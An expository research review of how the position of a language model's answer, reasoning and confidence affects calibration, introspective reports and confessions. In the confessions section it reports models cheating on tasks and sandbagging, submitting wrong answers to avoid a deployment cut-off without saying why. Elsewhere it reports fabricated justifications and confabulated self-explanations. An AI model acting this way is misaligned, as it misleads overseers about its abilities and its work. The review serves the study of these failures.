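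The two-stage model predicts that a language model's confidence should discriminate poorly between right and wrong answers when the answer first becomes fixed, and improve as the model goes on checking. None of these studies tests this directly, because none measures stated confidence relative to the commitment point. Yoon and colleagues cut traces at fixed tenths, while Scalena and colleagues located a commitment boundary but measured token probabilities instead of stated confidence.

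Cutting traces at each tenth of their length can hide what happens when the answer becomes fixed. Scalena and colleagues found that this point came much earlier for some models and questions than for others. If confidence became informative all at once at that point, the average across traces would still rise gradually. The steady improvement that Yoon and colleagues report is therefore compatible with sudden changes in individual traces.

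A direct test would find the last change in the forced answer for each trace, then ask the model for its confidence at set distances before and after that change, such as 5 and 20 sentences. It would need enough wrong answers to calculate AUROC at each distance. It should also compare questions of similar difficulty, since only long traces have 20 sentences left after the last change. If AUROC rose after that change, the later reasoning would be improving the model's self-knowledge. If confidence rose equally for right and wrong answers, the model would be growing more confident without getting better at telling them apart.

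A result from Carlon and colleagues suggests that further reasoning has difficulty overcoming an early mistake. They took unfinished Qwen traces that had produced a wrong forced answer. Answering immediately gave the right answer in 20% to 30% of cases, and a long continuation raised this only to between 27% and 38%. Between 36% and 56% of the continuations ended on the original wrong answer. They did not record whether the model's stated confidence fell in those cases, where a second stage of evaluation would be most useful.

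## Answer first or reasoning first

When a model settles on a wrong answer partway through its reasoning, further reasoning often fails to change it. The risk is greater when the output format asks for the answer first. This order can make the answer less accurate, because the reasoning comes too late to help, and can distort what the model later says about the answer, because the model is continuing text that already contains it. Most experiments on order have measured only accuracy, so the evidence about confidence comes mainly from studies that show a model its own earlier answer.

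### One question in both orders

In the question about the film that runs from 9:40 to 11:15, a model that reasons first can write down the two steps, 60 minutes and 35 minutes, and then only has to add them. If the format starts with "Answer:", the model has to produce the total without writing the steps first.

Suppose the model writes 75 before its explanation. An explanation that leads to 75 must include a false step, such as "10:40 to 11:15 is 15 minutes". The model might instead write the correct step and notice the conflict, but the 75 stays in the text, and a program that reads only the answer field will still record it.

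| Order of the output | What the confidence statement can draw on |
|---|---|
| Confidence, reasoning, answer | the question |
| Reasoning, answer, confidence | the question, the working and the answer it led to |
| Answer, confidence, reasoning | the question and the bare answer |
| Answer, reasoning, confidence | the question, the answer and an explanation that may have been fitted to it |

An ideal reporter would do at least as well in the last row as in the third, because the explanation might expose the mistake, but the false step may instead make a real model more confident in 75.

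### False support for a first answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied this problem in GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, both long since superseded. They wrote 500 yes-or-no questions of each of three kinds:

- whether a number is prime (the answer was always yes)
- whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college (always no)
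- whether a list of 12 flights contained a route between two cities (always no)

ChatGPT and GPT-4 both began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 39.9% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16.6%, and every wrong answer came with a justification. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685. In a new session, the researchers asked each model about the false claims in isolation. ChatGPT recognized 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 87%. Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing, meaning that an early mistake leads the model to make further false claims that it would otherwise reject.

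They suggest that these questions need more sequential steps than a model can carry out while producing one token. The model therefore has to guess, and then continues consistently with that guess.

The low accuracy is weak evidence about the models' general ability, because all the questions in each set had the same correct answer. A model that leaned towards "no" on primes would get nearly all of them wrong. It would also seem good at recognizing its false factors, because any factors it gave for a prime would be false and "no" would be the right reply. The experiment does show that the models usually defended a wrong answer instead of withdrawing it.

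Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt greatly reduced errors, because the models no longer had to guess an answer before reasoning. They answered all the senator questions correctly, and their error rates were at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors involved snowballing, in which a false step early in the reasoning led to others.

### Snowballing in newer models

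*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measured how one unsupported claim affects the next in longer factual answers. If $U_j$ means that claim *j* is unsupported and $S_j$ that it is supported, the relative risk is

$$RR = \frac{P(U_{j+1} \mid U_j)}{P(U_{j+1} \mid S_j)}$$

A ratio of 2 means an unsupported claim is twice as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. The ratio rose with model size from 1.28 to 2.85. Errors cluster partly because models are weak on certain topics and make many errors in answers about them. Among answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the ratio rose only from 1.08 to 1.71.

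Even this smaller effect may not be snowballing, since obscure details can cluster within an answer. The ratio can also rise because errors after supported claims become rarer, so a higher ratio doesn't show that larger models are less reliable overall, although the title suggests they are.

Errors also become harder to detect after they begin. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) found that signals based on token probabilities could detect the first token of a false passage with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but detection was only slightly better than chance for the tokens after it. Once the model has written the start of a wrong name, the rest of that name is a likely continuation. Averaging token probabilities over a long false statement can therefore hide the model's uncertainty at the start.

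Something similar happens when several models work in sequence. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), GPT-4o's rate of detecting false claims fell by 21.1 percentage points over four stages, as raw figures became part of an edited conclusion.

Reasoning models make such mistakes too, but sometimes recover. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) asked them whether they could colour a graph (a set of points joined by lines) under certain rules. All the models sometimes added lines that were not in the problem. Many of these responses still avoided a wrong answer, sometimes because the model noticed the mistake and sometimes because the extra line made no difference.

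### The order of fields in structured output

Developers often ask for answers in JSON, a format of named fields that other programs can read. The model writes the fields in order, so each value can depend on every field before it. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out that a value can also depend on its own field's name, which comes before it. A field called "reasoning" can therefore prompt the model to reason, but it only helps the answer if it comes before the answer field.

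Three small tests by software developers compared the two orders directly. Singh, in *Order of fields in Structured output can hurt LLMs output*, used arithmetic and symbolic puzzles. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs*, used reasoning questions from the LiveBench benchmark. *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?* asked models to identify a painting's style and, in a harder version, also to pick a string with a matching number of letters afterward.

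| Task | Model | Reasoning first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | GPT-4o-mini | 94.2% | 31.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | GPT-4o | 95.8% | 53.8% |
| Joining the last letters of names | GPT-4o-mini | 90.0% | 2.7% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | GPT-4o-mini | 79.7% | 14.2% |
| LiveBench reasoning | GPT-4o | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| Painting style | GPT-4o | 51.0% | 49.6% |
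| Painting style | GPT-4.1 | 50.4% | 52.3% |
| Painting style, then letter counting | GPT-4.1-mini | 10.2% | 3.9% |

Whether the answer or the reasoning came first mattered a great deal when the model needed written steps and hardly at all when it had to recognize a style. This matches the probe results, in which probes could read an answer before the reasoning mainly on questions the model could answer without reasoning. The result on the harder painting task is unclear, because only GPT-4.1-mini clearly benefited from reasoning first and no model scored above 11%.

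At least some questions in the LiveBench comparison included an instruction to think step by step and then answer, which contradicts an answer-first format. The conflicting instructions may have lowered accuracy somewhat. None of the three tests recorded confidence, so they don't show whether the models' confidence fell along with their accuracy when they answered first.

More recent results also favor reasoning first for models that are not reasoning privately. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) tested models on a classification task where the label definitions appeared only in the description of the output format. Adding a reasoning field before the label raised accuracy from 77% to 98% for GPT-4.1, from 80% to 100% for GPT-5.4 without reasoning, and from 54% to 78% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison format had no reasoning field, so these results show that reasoning before the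 label helps, but not how putting it after the label would affect accuracy.

Software can also change the order without the developer noticing. *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs* traced a drop in Gemini's scores to a step that sorted the field names alphabetically, which put "answer" before "reasoning". *Multimodal Structured Generation* (2024) had the same problem with an older tool and avoided it by naming the fields "1_reasoning" and "2_answer".

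### Separating order from format

Structured output often relies on constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the required format. If this blocking itself damaged the model's reasoning, field order would be only part of the problem. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that it does not. Let $P(Y^*)$ be the probability of the correct answer given a fixed prompt and reasoning trace, and let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step *t* of that answer. With constrained decoding, the probability becomes

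$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

No $Z_t$ can exceed 1, so the probability of the correct answer cannot fall if the format permits that answer. For example, if a one-token answer has a probability of 0.6 and invalid tokens total 0.2, blocking the invalid tokens raises the answer's probability to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Consistent with this, Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding matched or beat ordinary decoding on open-weight models when they kept the prompt and format the same.

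The proof assumes a fixed reasoning trace, but an answer-first format changes the trace. Although the model can still give the correct answer, it cannot first write the steps that would have made that answer probable.

Asking for a justification after the answer can still help a little. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) reports better performance from non-thinking models when the prompt tells them to answer immediately and then justify it. The justification can't have improved an answer that came before it, but the instruction could have, because it comes before the answer. Comparing answer-first formats with an answer-only format would show how large this effect is.

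Reasoning first can also make answers worse. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) describes three cases where a model that answers questions about images was right when it answered first and wrong when it reasoned first. In one, the reasoning turned a question about what was visible into a question about which foods usually go together. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

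*Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) proposes asking each question twice, once with the answer first and once with the reasoning first, and comparing the answers. If they conflict, at least one must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, since a model that has firmly learned something false would give the same wrong answer both times.

### Models as judges

Developers also use language models to grade other models' text. The grading model can explain its score before or after giving it, and the same argument about order applies because the score is its answer. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) states that having the model explain its scores usually makes them more accurate and closer to the scores people give.

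One direct comparison found the opposite. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used OLMo2-32B, an open-weight model, to grade short continuations of text from 0 to 2. The model's scores agreed better with human annotations when the prompt asked for the score before the explanation. This order also reduced token use from about 150 per judgement to 10, which suggests that the researchers stopped the model before it explained anything.

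The result may apply mainly to judgements that need little working, like those about painting styles. Checking a proof is more like answering the arithmetic questions, and a judge that scores a proof before checking its steps would probably do worse. Agreement with people also doesn't show whether a judge's confidence is lower for its unreliable scores. Researchers could test this by asking the judge for its confidence in the same score before and after the explanation, and comparing the AUROCs.

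### Holding on to an answer and giving in to criticism

A visible answer can affect confidence even when the model writes no explanation for it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, isolated this effect by asking Gemma 3 12B twice which of two latitudes was right for a city. The second prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included either no advice or advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%.

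With no advice, the model never changed its first answer when that answer was visible, but sometimes did when it was hidden. When the advice disagreed with its first answer, the model switched 85.0% of the time if that answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible.

The experiment compared the model's final confidence in its first answer with that of an ideal observer. If the model starts with confidence *p* and an adviser of accuracy *a* disagrees, the ideal confidence is

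$$\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)a}$$

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63% and it should keep its answer. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, its confidence would fall to about 37% and it would switch answers. Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence by close to the right amount.

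| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agrees with the first answer | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Disagrees with the first answer | −0.300 | 0.086 |

With no advice, seeing its own answer made the model 21 percentage points more confident than the ideal. When its answer was hidden, advice that disagreed with it made the model 30 points less confident than the ideal. When the model could see its answer and the advice disagreed with it, the two errors partly cancelled out, so its confidence looked fairly reasonable.

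The overreaction to disagreement was so strong that worthless advice could change the model's answer. On a two-option question, an adviser who is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin toss. Yet when its answer was hidden, Gemma usually switched to such an adviser's choice if its confidence was below 77%.

Further tests ruled out some simple explanations. On a trivial task, choosing the even number from a pair, the researchers replaced the model's correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it was not just copying the answer it saw. When they told the model that the visible answer came from another model, it was no longer more likely to keep visible answers than hidden ones, changing 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones.

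In the 2026 *Nature Machine Intelligence* version, Kumaran and colleagues describe the two effects as competing biases, one towards consistency with an earlier choice and one towards overreacting to contradiction. They measured confidence from token probabilities, so the effects may differ in size for verbal confidence. In the later *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) argues that token probabilities follow correctness while verbal confidence reflects how ready a model is to commit to its answer. If so, a visible commitment could affect verbal confidence even more.

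### Same response, later turn or fresh conversation

A model can rate its confidence in an answer in the same response, in a later turn where the answer still appears as its own message, or in a new conversation where the answer appears in the user's message. These methods differ in how strongly the conversation marks the answer as the model's own.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) compared all three on software problems. The model wrote a patch, which is a change to a program's code, and rated how likely it was to be correct. The researchers then ran the project's tests to see whether the patch worked.

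| Where the model rates its own patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same response | 0.89 |
| Later turn, patch shown as its own | 0.92 |
| New conversation, patch shown by the user | 0.99 |

In the later turn, the model rated a failing patch above a working one in about 8% of pairs, compared with 1% in the new conversation. Ratings of bad patches rose more than ratings of good ones, so subtracting a constant from every rating would not solve the problem. For patches written by a different model, the AUROC was 0.99 in the later-turn format too.

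This is one of the clearest cases of self-knowledge getting worse without any loss of information. Both conversations contained the same problem and patch, so an ideal reporter would have given the same rating. The exact figures need some caution, because 0.99 is surprisingly high for predicting test results by reading code. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the model was GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.

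Telling the model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference, usually less than half a point on a ten-point risk scale. Kumaran and colleagues, however, found that naming another author removed the bias. Both findings could be true if the bias depends on the answer appearing as the model's own earlier message. A label in the user's message may be too weak to produce the bias, while a statement that someone else wrote the answer may be enough to cancel it.

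*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* also compared models' confidence in the same answer when it appeared in the model's message and when it appeared in the user's. On multiple-choice questions, six open-weight models stated confidence that was on average 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as their own. For GPT-5.2 the difference was 11 points. If the models were flattering the user, they would have stated higher confidence in the user's answers.

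The paper recommends presenting the answer as the user's because this improved calibration, but the multiple-choice test made that improvement almost inevitable. The test presented each of the four options in turn as the answer, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and nearly anything that lowered confidence would improve calibration. The paper doesn't report AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Khullar and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence that a fresh conversation helps a model tell its own right and wrong answers apart.

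*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) takes the separation further by asking for confidence in a separate task from answering. This reduced overconfidence on two sets of exam questions, but GPT-4o's confidence still varied less with difficulty than people's did.

### Models that think before the first field

A reasoning model writes its trace before any visible field. Even if the visible output begins with "Answer: 95", the model may already have worked through both steps of the film question. It can also use that trace to fill in a confidence field placed before the answer, so the field does not report pre-answer confidence in the usual sense. The order of visible fields should therefore matter much less for these models.

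Little evidence supports this. *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?* makes the same prediction but tests no reasoning models. In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, GPT-5.4 scored 80% without reasoning and close to 100% with a medium amount, even though the format had no reasoning field. Private reasoning apparently served the same purpose as a visible field. However, GPT-5.5 reached a similar score with its reasoning switched off, so the task is too easy to show how order affects the strongest models.

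Private reasoning does not remove a model's bias toward its earlier answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also tended to keep an answer it could see. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned when rating the security risk of its own code, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) shows how an earlier answer can influence a model's reasoning. The researchers inserted an answer as the model's own previous message, then asked it to explain its reasoning without relying on that message. On a psychology question, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured option A, then noted that the original answer was B, found an argument for B and chose it.

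When a reasoning model is asked for its confidence in the same response as its answer, it can use its whole trace, including any doubts and failed attempts, but it may also be more inclined to defend that answer. Asking in a fresh conversation removes that pressure but may also remove the trace. An experiment could separate these effects by presenting the answer as the model's own or as someone else's, with and without the trace, and measuring the AUROC of the model's confidence in all four conditions. Repeating the experiment with the answer field before and after the explanation would show whether their order still matters when the model has already reasoned before writing either.

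## Reports about how an answer was reached

Most of the self-reports discussed so far were about whether an answer is right. People also ask models how they got an answer, or whether they followed their instructions. Position matters differently for these questions. A model can judge whether 95 is right from the question and the number, whatever process produced it. To describe that process, it needs evidence of what happened, which the text may not contain.

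### Rereading the text and using past computation

Suppose a model answers the film question with 95 and the user asks how it got there. If the trace with "60 + 35 = 95" is still in the conversation, the model can copy the steps from it, as could any other reader. If the model answered immediately, it did the calculation in its hidden states. Later tokens can attend to those states, so the information isn't necessarily lost, but the model must have learned to find it and put it into words. Otherwise it can only offer a plausible method, based on how people usually explain such sums.

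Some facts about the process never reach the hidden states. Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the program picks tokens, takes effect after the model's last layer. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that Comsa and Shanahan found a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Later work showed that the model's report followed the style of the sentence, not the actual setting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models predicted their own temperature no better than that of other models. A model can therefore give a correct self-report just by rereading its text.

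Researchers say a model has privileged access when it can report something about itself that an outsider with the same text could not. The outsider has to be a different model, because a fresh copy would compute the same hidden states from that text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed. In one study, a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements about grammar matched their own token probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Neither study asked a model how it had reached a particular answer.

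### Explaining a sum after giving the answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known mismatch between a model's method and its explanation. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. They approximated parts of the model with millions of "features", many of which respond to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 9. Then they traced which features influenced the answer.

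The model used two parallel paths. One estimated the sum as "near 92". The other used the memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combined the two to get 95.

They then told the model to answer the same question in one word and, in the next turn, asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. For this answer, the tracing method found the same two paths as before and no carrying step.

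The explanation was partly right, since the model had combined the 6 and the 9. Lindsey and colleagues also found good evidence that this step affects what the model writes. In a journal citation where the model had to predict the year 1995, they replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", and the model predicted 1998 instead. The evidence that the model did not carry the 1 is weaker. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small part of the model's computation, so it could have missed a carrying step. A single sum also doesn't show how often such explanations are wrong.

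Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but developed its method of adding during training without anyone specifying the steps. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) offers some support from a different task. During training, accurate self-reports lagged far behind the model's ability to make the decisions they described, then emerged suddenly. A model may therefore need to learn to describe a method separately from learning to use it.

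The experimenters asked for the explanation only after the answer. Asking for it first might make it more accurate, but partly by changing how the model reaches the answer. Once the model has written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", it can use those words to answer, much as small models used their written steps in Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic problems. The explanation would then fit the new answer but would not show how the model adds when it answers immediately.

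### Asking whether the model meant to write a word

A model might be better at reporting what it intended to write than how it calculated something. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested reports of intention. The prompt showed Claude a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey then filled in Claude's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked in the next turn whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude usually replied that it had been an accident.

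Lindsey then repeated the conversation while adding a "bread" vector to the hidden states at the sentence preceding the inserted reply. He had built the vector by taking the model's hidden states when it was asked to talk about bread and subtracting its average states when it was asked about other words. With this vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it.

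The test used 50 pairs of sentences and words, and its controls make the result fairly convincing:

- Adding the vector for a different word did not have the same effect, so the vector had to match the inserted reply.
- Adding the matching vector after the reply, at the question about intent, did not have the same effect either.
- The effect appeared only in a limited range of layers, strongest slightly past the middle of the model.

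The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, and smaller in many others. The count of accepted words is somewhat generous because it includes replies in which the model first claimed the word and then backed away.

The model's report therefore depended on hidden states from before the reply, not only on the visible words. But those states may not record an intention. The model could have used the states at the sentence, which now suggested bread, to work out again which word it would have chosen. Lindsey describes a range of possibilities between checking a stored prediction and recomputing one from the text. In any case, the model claimed to have chosen a word that it had not, so using past states does not guarantee an accurate report.

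### When the model makes the comparison

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied when a model decides whether its reply was prefilled, meaning that someone else wrote the first few words. They told Llama-3.1-70B to answer a question and then report whether its answer had been prefilled. The questions came in pairs, with one open question, such as "Think of a food", and one that named a topic, such as haggis.

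When a model processes a token, it stores vectors that later tokens use to attend to it. G. and Lindsey overwrote the stored vectors for the open question with those for the specific one. If the model had freely written about another food, the swap could make it report a prefill that never happened. This worked in each of the eight subject areas for at least one timing of the swap, and in five of them when the swap came at the first generated token.

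In the reverse test, they prefilled an answer to the open question with "Haggis is", and the model detected it. After they swapped in the vectors for the question about haggis, the model no longer detected the prefill. Across five subject areas, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap. It fell to below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

The swap worked even when made after the answer was complete, just before the model began to assess it. G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares the answer with its earlier intention only when it is about to report. Confidence seems to work differently, since Kumaran and colleagues found an evaluation of the answer at the line break, before any request for a rating. A probe applied before the model starts to report might therefore find its confidence but no judgment about whether the answer was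 prefilled.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the model stores an intention, because the swapped vectors contain the whole question, including the request to describe haggis. An answer about another food would look wrong because it doesn't address the question the model now attends to. A better test would change the planned topic without changing the question. Lindsey's experiment came closer to this, since he also checked whether Claude could still copy out the original sentence while he was adding the vector.

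### Noticing an altered state

In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its hidden states and asked whether it detected one. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials, at the best injection strength and at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Injecting at that layer had no effect in the inserted-word experiment, so different mechanisms probably produce the two kinds of report. Anthropic's publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

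A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before it wrote the injected word, because afterwards it could have noticed the word in its own text. With injections at later layers, the model did notice the word this way. In one case, it denied detecting anything, wrote "My current mental state feels like my typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself. The later report was more accurate because the model could reread the word it had written.

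In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, counting only coherent replies.

| | Reported an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9%, depending on layer | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

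With so few control trials, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. Two other results support this. Putting the injected word into the model's earlier reply increased correct naming more than it increased detection, and Qwen named the concept far less often when they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Correct names also tended to appear later in the reply than wrong guesses, so a continuing injection probably pushes the model toward the right word as it writes.

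Qwen may have reported some injections without detecting them. In many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a layer and strength where it did better, the injection led it to claim that it felt as though it had hands in 29% of coherent replies. It reported injections in itself more often than that, so a general willingness to agree with strange suggestions explains only part of the result.

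Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models could tell an injection into their hidden states from an unusual prompt. In some trials, the researchers left the hidden states alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these trials as injections. The models still did poorly when "manipulated text" was added as a third option, so the earlier errors might not be due only to having to choose between an injection and nothing. With the third option, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

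Singh and colleagues conclude only that success on the original test cannot establish introspection, not that these models lack it. A signal that something is unusual could still be useful, and it may be more specific than their results suggest. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports that models could identify which position researchers had altered while the visible text stayed the same.

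Models may also detect more than they report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removing the directions associated with refusing requests improved detection by about 50%, and adding a trained vector improved it by about 75%. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that training a model to report low-level internal signals required changes at the token where it makes the report. In such cases, the model may be limited by its ability to use the information when asked. If so, waiting longer to ask would not help.

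### Confessions after the answer

Questions about a model's conduct are often easier for it to answer, because much of the evidence is in the text. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, to write a separate report after its answer in response to a system message. In the report, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements.

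A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. The model can therefore cheat on a task, keep the reward for cheating, and earn another reward for admitting it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty should usually earn more reward even if the scorer is easy to fool. For example, if the scorer accepts a false denial half the time and an honest admission 80% of the time, the model earns more on average by admitting the cheating. Admissions should be easier to verify because the model can point to the evidence.

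In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but did not get the counts right. In its confession, the model honestly reported that it had failed this requirement. It did not need privileged access to do so, because it could have counted the words again, and its reasoning trace also contained a remark that the counts might not be exact.

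OpenAI reports an average false negative rate of 4.4% on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It counts a false negative when the model broke an instruction and then did not confess. The 4.4% appears to be a share of all responses, so the share of violations that went unreported would be higher. It would be 8.8% if the model broke instructions in half of its responses, and 22% if it did so in a fifth of them.

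Almost all the missed violations came from confusion, such as unclear instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. A later report doesn't solve this, because the same model that made the mistake has to recognize it. Gemma had the same difficulty when it checked its own trivia answers.

Training improved the confessions. Afterwards, the model more often admitted that it had failed an objective and less often wrote that it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. When it had not misbehaved, its reports were already mostly accurate and changed little.

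Confessions appeared to get worse on one test for sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. The prompt included a warning that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline. They also fit the difference between conduct and motive, since a reader can see a wrong answer in the text but not necessarily the reason for it.

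Results were also mixed when the researchers gave the confessions to a monitor, a second model that looks for certain behaviour. In many tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning trace. Barak and colleagues point out that these tests measure influences on the answer, while the confessions are about broken rules.

Confessions still worked when the model answered without a reasoning trace, so they don't depend entirely on rereading one, though the model could still reread its answer. Barak and colleagues note that a confessing model can also attend to its earlier hidden states, and they plan to test whether it reports more accurately on its own transcripts than on another model's. That comparison would help show how much confessions depend on the model's earlier computation. The violations in both sets of transcripts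 should be equally obvious, or one set might be easier to judge.

### Statements inside the reasoning

A reasoning trace also contains self-reports, such as "let me check again". This one is accurate if the model then checks, but it can mislead a reader who takes it to mean that the answer is undecided, because models also write such phrases after the commitment boundary.

A statement a model makes while reasoning does not always reflect the real process more closely than one it makes later. In one description posted with *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Claude settles on the result of a calculation and then finds steps that lead to it. Such a trace would give a false impression of how the model chose the number even if every step were correct.

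Confessions and reasoning traces are trained differently. Training rewards confessions for honesty, while Barak and colleagues describe the trace as free to contain whatever helps the model with its task. The trace can therefore reveal things nobody thought to ask about. A confession is more structured, but it may leave out anything the request doesn't cover.

A model's report after its final answer could correct a misleading statement in its reasoning trace. To test this, researchers could interrupt the trace at several points, make the model answer, and find where its answer last changes. After the final answer, they could ask the model whether it was still undecided when it made each check after that point. Asking a different model the same questions about the same trace would show how much can be inferred from the text alone.

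### What researchers have varied

Several of these experiments involve position, but most of them changed when the researchers intervened, not when the model reported.

| Report | What the experiments varied | Effect of reporting later |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a concept was injected | Position of the report within one reply | Can help once the word appears in the text |
| Which concept was injected | Position of the report within one reply | Correct names tend to come later, probably because the injection continues |
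| Whether the model meant to write a word | When researchers altered the hidden states | Not tested |
| How the model added two numbers | Nothing about position | Not tested |
| Whether the model followed instructions | Training, and whether there was a reasoning trace | Not tested |
| Whether a check in the trace could still change the answer | Nothing about position | Not tested |

A report on conduct should usually be more reliable after the answer, because the model cannot check whether it broke an instruction until it has answered. It is unclear whether the report should come immediately or several turns later. A delay gives the model more text to consider, but the model could lose evidence if the system deletes the reasoning trace in the meantime. There is little reason to expect a delay to help reports on method. In the addition example, the model had all the earlier hidden states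 available and still described a method that the researchers could not find.

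## Training confidence statements for a set position

A model may describe its method badly because training never rewarded accurate descriptions. Accurate confidence statements are easier to train, since a program can check the answer and then score the stated percentage. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many responses, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers have used this method to train models to state their confidence before the answer, after it, or both.

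### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason, answer and then state a confidence $q$. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

RLCR scores an answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the squared difference between that score and the model's stated confidence $q$. A right answer given with 90% confidence therefore earns 0.99, a wrong one with 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one with 10% earns −0.01. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$, which is highest when the model states the true probability. The expected reward is then $p^2$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

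Both parts of the reward are necessary. Without the $c$ at the front, a model could earn the maximum reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) saw something like this when they trained a model on correctness first and then on confidence alone. Asked a simple question about vectors, the model stated a confidence of 0.003 and replied that it needed more context.

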